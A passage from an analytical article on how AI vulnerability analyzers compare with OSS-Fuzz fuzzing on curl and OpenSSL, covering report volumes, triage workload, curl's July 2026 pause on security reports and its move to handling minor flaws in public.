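Aisle accounts for 35 CVEs in about a year, compared with six that credit OSS-Fuzz since 2017. Aisle's CVEs show that heavily fuzzed code still contained dozens of vulnerabilities that AI analyzers could help people find, but they are much less useful for deciding which method is better.

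The developers had already fixed everything OSS-Fuzz had reported when the AI analyzers arrived, so nobody knows how many of those bugs the new tools would have found. CVE counts also leave out bugs that fuzzing catches before release. They are starting to leave out bugs caught by AI too, because GitHub's Copilot and a tool called Augment Code now review proposed changes to curl and regularly find bugs that the developers fix before merging.

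OSS-Fuzz mostly runs unattended with a harness that a few people maintain, while Aisle had several engineers working on curl over the course of a year, and Stenberg says they put in a lot of time and energy. Counting flaws also gives a LOW-severity flaw in an option that hardly anyone uses the same weight as the HTTP/2 flaw.

Nobody has fairly compared AI analyzers with fuzzing on curl. A fair comparison would apply both to the code as it was in mid-2017, before OSS-Fuzz, with the same computing budget and number of working hours. Even then the result would be doubtful, because the training data of today's language models probably includes curl's later fixes and advisories.

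Planting new flaws in the code would avoid that problem. The US defence research agency DARPA did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final in August 2025 included curl among its targets. But the contest compared the teams' AI tools with one another, not with OSS-Fuzz.

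## How maintainers weigh accurate AI reports

Curl's maintainers have no fair comparison to go by, so they judge AI findings one at a time as they arrive. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026 that a new report came in every 20 hours on average. Slop had almost vanished, and he called the good reports that replaced it "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is".

### More than one report a day

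By Stenberg's count in April, the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same rate as before AI and three times the 5% of mid-2025. Another 43% or so of the year's reports described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. The two figures cover slightly different months, but together they suggest that nearly 60% of reports pointed to a real mistake, compared with 35% in the first five and a half years of the bug bounty.

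Accurate reports take longer to handle than bad ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that each report takes hours to days of work. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report per day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described spending almost all his days on them. He had long worked 50 hours a week on curl, but his wife was now worried about his hours for the first time.

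Finding possible flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

Stenberg repeatedly underestimated how many vulnerabilities curl would publish in 2026. In April he thought it might be close to 50, and in late May he estimated 55. According to *Daniel's week* of September 18, curl had published 45 by then and had at least 20 more waiting. The October release added 24, and according to *Daniel's week* of December 5, another 19 were due out with the next release four days later, which would bring the year's total to about 88. Each vulnerability also requires work on older versions of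 curl that the project still supports. In October alone, this work took 55 separate patches, according to *Daniel's week* of October 16.

In April, someone suggested to Stenberg that AI findings might level off within a few years, as fuzzing findings did. By December, there was little sign of them leveling off.

### Forty-five claims, five vulnerabilities

After Anthropic found the serious HTTP/2 upload flaw, curl joined OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service. Early on November 5, the curl team received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one of them MEDIUM and the rest LOW. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later.

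Stenberg published the team's verdicts on the 45 two weeks later:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

So 91% of the reports in the batch correctly identified something wrong with the code, but 11% were right that it was a vulnerability. If libcurl crashes when an application sets two rare options and then closes a transfer halfway through, a short test program can prove that the crash happens, and AI tools now write such programs well. But calling the crash a vulnerability requires knowing whether an attacker could cause it and whether any real application does these things in that order, and much of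 that information isn't in curl's source code.

In its first five years on curl, OSS-Fuzz contributed to six CVEs and at least 36 other bug fixes, almost the same ratio as OSS Scanner's five CVEs and 36 other fixes. But OSS-Fuzz reported crashes as it found them over several years and left the developers to decide what they meant, while OSS Scanner sent all 45 of its findings at once and called them all vulnerabilities.

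The 11% also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The team has been gradually raising its requirements for a LOW vulnerability, so some unlikely problems that it might have given a CVE earlier in the year now count as plain bugs. This makes the 11% hard to compare with the 15 to 16% from April.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too long and "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Many came with a suggested patch. A few of those patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the text and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unfixed when he published the results.

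He added that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving might not save much work, however. He acknowledged in the same post that other people with capable tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. A second batch, of 25 findings, arrived in the first week of December. Anthropic rated all of them LOW, and the team postponed them until after the release.

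An earlier delivery from Aisle shows that it matters a great deal whether findings are labeled as vulnerabilities. In September the company sent curl 160 problems it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, many with patches, and said that none was a vulnerability. In *Daniel's week* of September 25, Stenberg described the team choosing which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Aisle had sent more than three times as many findings as OSS Scanner's 45, but nobody had to establish first whether users were in danger.

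### Real flaws that nobody runs into

People who object to AI often tell Stenberg to ignore what it finds. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that doing so would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities because of who or what found them. He also objected to calling the reports slop, because they are usually correct. No law requires an open-source project to fix anything, but some of curl's developers sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases.

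Two days earlier, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) had complained about many of these flaws. AI models try strange sequences of calls and combinations of options until something unexpected happens, and libcurl has so many options and protocols that the combinations are almost endless. Often no real application would do the same, or the problem would occur every time, so any programmer who tried it would notice at once. He argued that a CVE for such a flaw protects nobody, yet makes work for the project and for everyone who has to respond to it. He intends to reject more of these claims on the ground that the flaws don't hurt any users.

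The two positions are compatible as long as the maintainers can tell which combinations people use, but they often can't. Stenberg notes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that Apple has shipped curl in its operating systems for 25 years and that the project has never worked with the company. Rarity also isn't enough to dismiss a flaw. The HTTP/2 upload flaw also needed unlikely circumstances, but the team rated it HIGH because the worst outcome was so bad.

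### The July pause

By June the security team wanted a rest. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports by any route from July 1 until the morning of August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts. He wrote that the team would read about any emergency in August. The project delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.

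A user objected in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* that announcing the July pause two weeks ahead let attackers know exactly when to look for flaws. A second, formal objection was that the rules for organisations that issue their own CVE numbers, as curl does, require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg judged the risk minimal and went ahead.

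He later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and working on neglected code. He ignored the one report that reached his private email, and no emergency came up. He couldn't yet say whether attackers had gained anything from the month, but he would be surprised if they had.

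No company bought a support contract to keep its access during July. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, but many of them may not have known about the pause. It gave the team time to recover but didn't reduce the number of flaws waiting to be reported. The next two releases, in September and October, came with 34 CVEs in total.

### Handling minor flaws in public

In mid-October, the curl team received about ten reports a day for several days. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of October 24 that he had planned to catch up on a free Saturday, but instead spent most of the following week sorting, fixing and dismissing new reports. The influx led the team to decide to handle LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public, starting on October 26. The team had been able to judge quickly that over 90% of submissions in recent years were less serious than HIGH, so the new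 rule covers nearly all reports.

Stenberg hoped that with public reports, more people would share the work, including checking fixes, though he didn't expect a public report to take less work than a private one. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, researchers give the fixes to their AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby. He wanted them to do that before the release.

curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so attackers could know about a flaw for most of that time before users get a fixed version. Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it. He was less concerned that somebody would post a HIGH-severity flaw publicly by mistake, because researchers almost never understate their findings.

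Other maintainers think secrecy has already lost much of its value. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers can find the same flaws by running a language model themselves. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, sees little point in keeping a flaw secret if someone else may find it with a widely available tool and publish it the next day.

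Valsorda's own argument suggests a risk, however. He thinks attackers probably find it as hard as defenders do to tell which of a model's findings are real. When curl's team publicly confirms a vulnerability and assigns it a severity, it does that work for them. Attackers may not gain much from LOW flaws, but the concern is harder to dismiss for MEDIUM ones.

The change did attract help. In *Daniel's week* of November 21, Stenberg reported that curl had merged code from over 200 people during the year, more than ever before, and he thought the public reports gave newcomers more places to start. Many of the newcomers use AI too, so he now spends more time reviewing their work. The team received eight vulnerability reports that week and confirmed none of them. Because the reports were already on the public tracker, turning them into ordinary bugs took hardly any effort.

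### OpenSSL, Go and the Linux kernel

More than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same rise in good reports. They were answering a quick social media poll, which he called unscientific, and he expected many other projects to confirm the trend. A summary titled *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood* describes a rise over two years from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Those figures can't be curl's, since it was getting a little over one a day at the time. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, dated the change to about March 2026, the month Stenberg thought it had reached curl.

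OpenSSL's executive director, Caswell (2026), wrote in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. A little over 400 reports in twelve months led to 43 CVEs, or roughly one in ten. He added that the other reports took at least as much expert attention, because showing that a bug can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

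OpenSSL's maintainers value what the tools find. In January 2026 they published twelve vulnerabilities, all reported by Aisle, and Tomáš Mráz of the OpenSSL Foundation praised the high quality of the reports. His statement appears on Aisle's own site, and OpenSSL lists Aisle as a supporter, so it isn't a disinterested review. OpenSSL's records support the claim that Aisle reported all twelve, though it sometimes shared the credit. *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two Aisle researchers and a third person from elsewhere with one of the twelve.

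Aisle's list of the flaws allows a rough comparison with OpenSSL's fuzzing, though Caswell doesn't make one. Ten of the twelve flaws caused crashes, memory corruption or memory exhaustion, which a fuzzer can detect. The other two were a signing operation that silently cut off its input and a fault in an encryption mode. In curl, only 17% of the year's confirmed vulnerabilities were memory-safety mistakes. So in OpenSSL, AI analyzers apparently did well at finding the kinds of bugs that fuzzing is meant to find, probably in code that the existing harnesses didn't reach or with inputs that random changes rarely produce.

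OpenSSL's maintainers also run Aisle's analyzer on proposed changes. According to Aisle, the analyzer caught several flaws in 2025 before they reached a release, including one in which OpenSSL would have freed the same memory twice.

Valsorda draws a more radical conclusion than Caswell. He writes that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a prompt answer because the researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now that maintainers can run the same models, he thinks an inbox full of reports is about as useful as a model's raw output. Curl's experience only partly supports this. In August, when two of the best-known tools were finding nothing new, Aisle found six more vulnerabilities, so outsiders with better tools or more patience still had something to offer.

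Having someone else check AI findings first can save maintainers work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

### AI that writes harnesses and patches

Google has been using language models to improve fuzzing. In August 2023 the OSS-Fuzz team announced it would use the models to write harnesses for code that had none, so that fuzzers could reach it. By November 2024 this had found 26 vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, and Google (2024) called it one of the first that language models had discovered in critical software.

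In this arrangement, a model's mistakes create less work for maintainers. A badly written harness can still cause false alarms, but the fuzzer must produce a crash, so the method doesn't rely on the model to identify flaws. It suits gaps like the one in curl's HSTS code, where the harness had never turned on the relevant option. It is less useful for logic errors, which sanitizers don't detect.

In July 2026 Google added automatic repairs to OSS-Fuzz. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash and the source code to an AI agent called CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its tests. Google's engineers also review each patch during the trial period. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that refuse AI-written code.

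Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work at Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, defend fuzzing in *From Finding to Fixing*. They argue that its reports are almost never false, whereas AI scanners often produce many false positives and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Their description of AI scanners doesn't fit curl's recent experience very well. Only four of OSS Scanner's 45 findings failed to identify a real problem, and Anthropic does the scanning on its own machines. Stenberg has also noticed that AI reports now often include a good reproducer, a test that triggers the problem. Good reproducers used to be one of the main advantages of OSS-Fuzz reports.

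Automatic patches could save a lot of work in a project where fuzzing still finds many memory errors. But curl gets only a handful of alarms a year from OSS-Fuzz, and its maintainers spend most of their time deciding which reports describe vulnerabilities.
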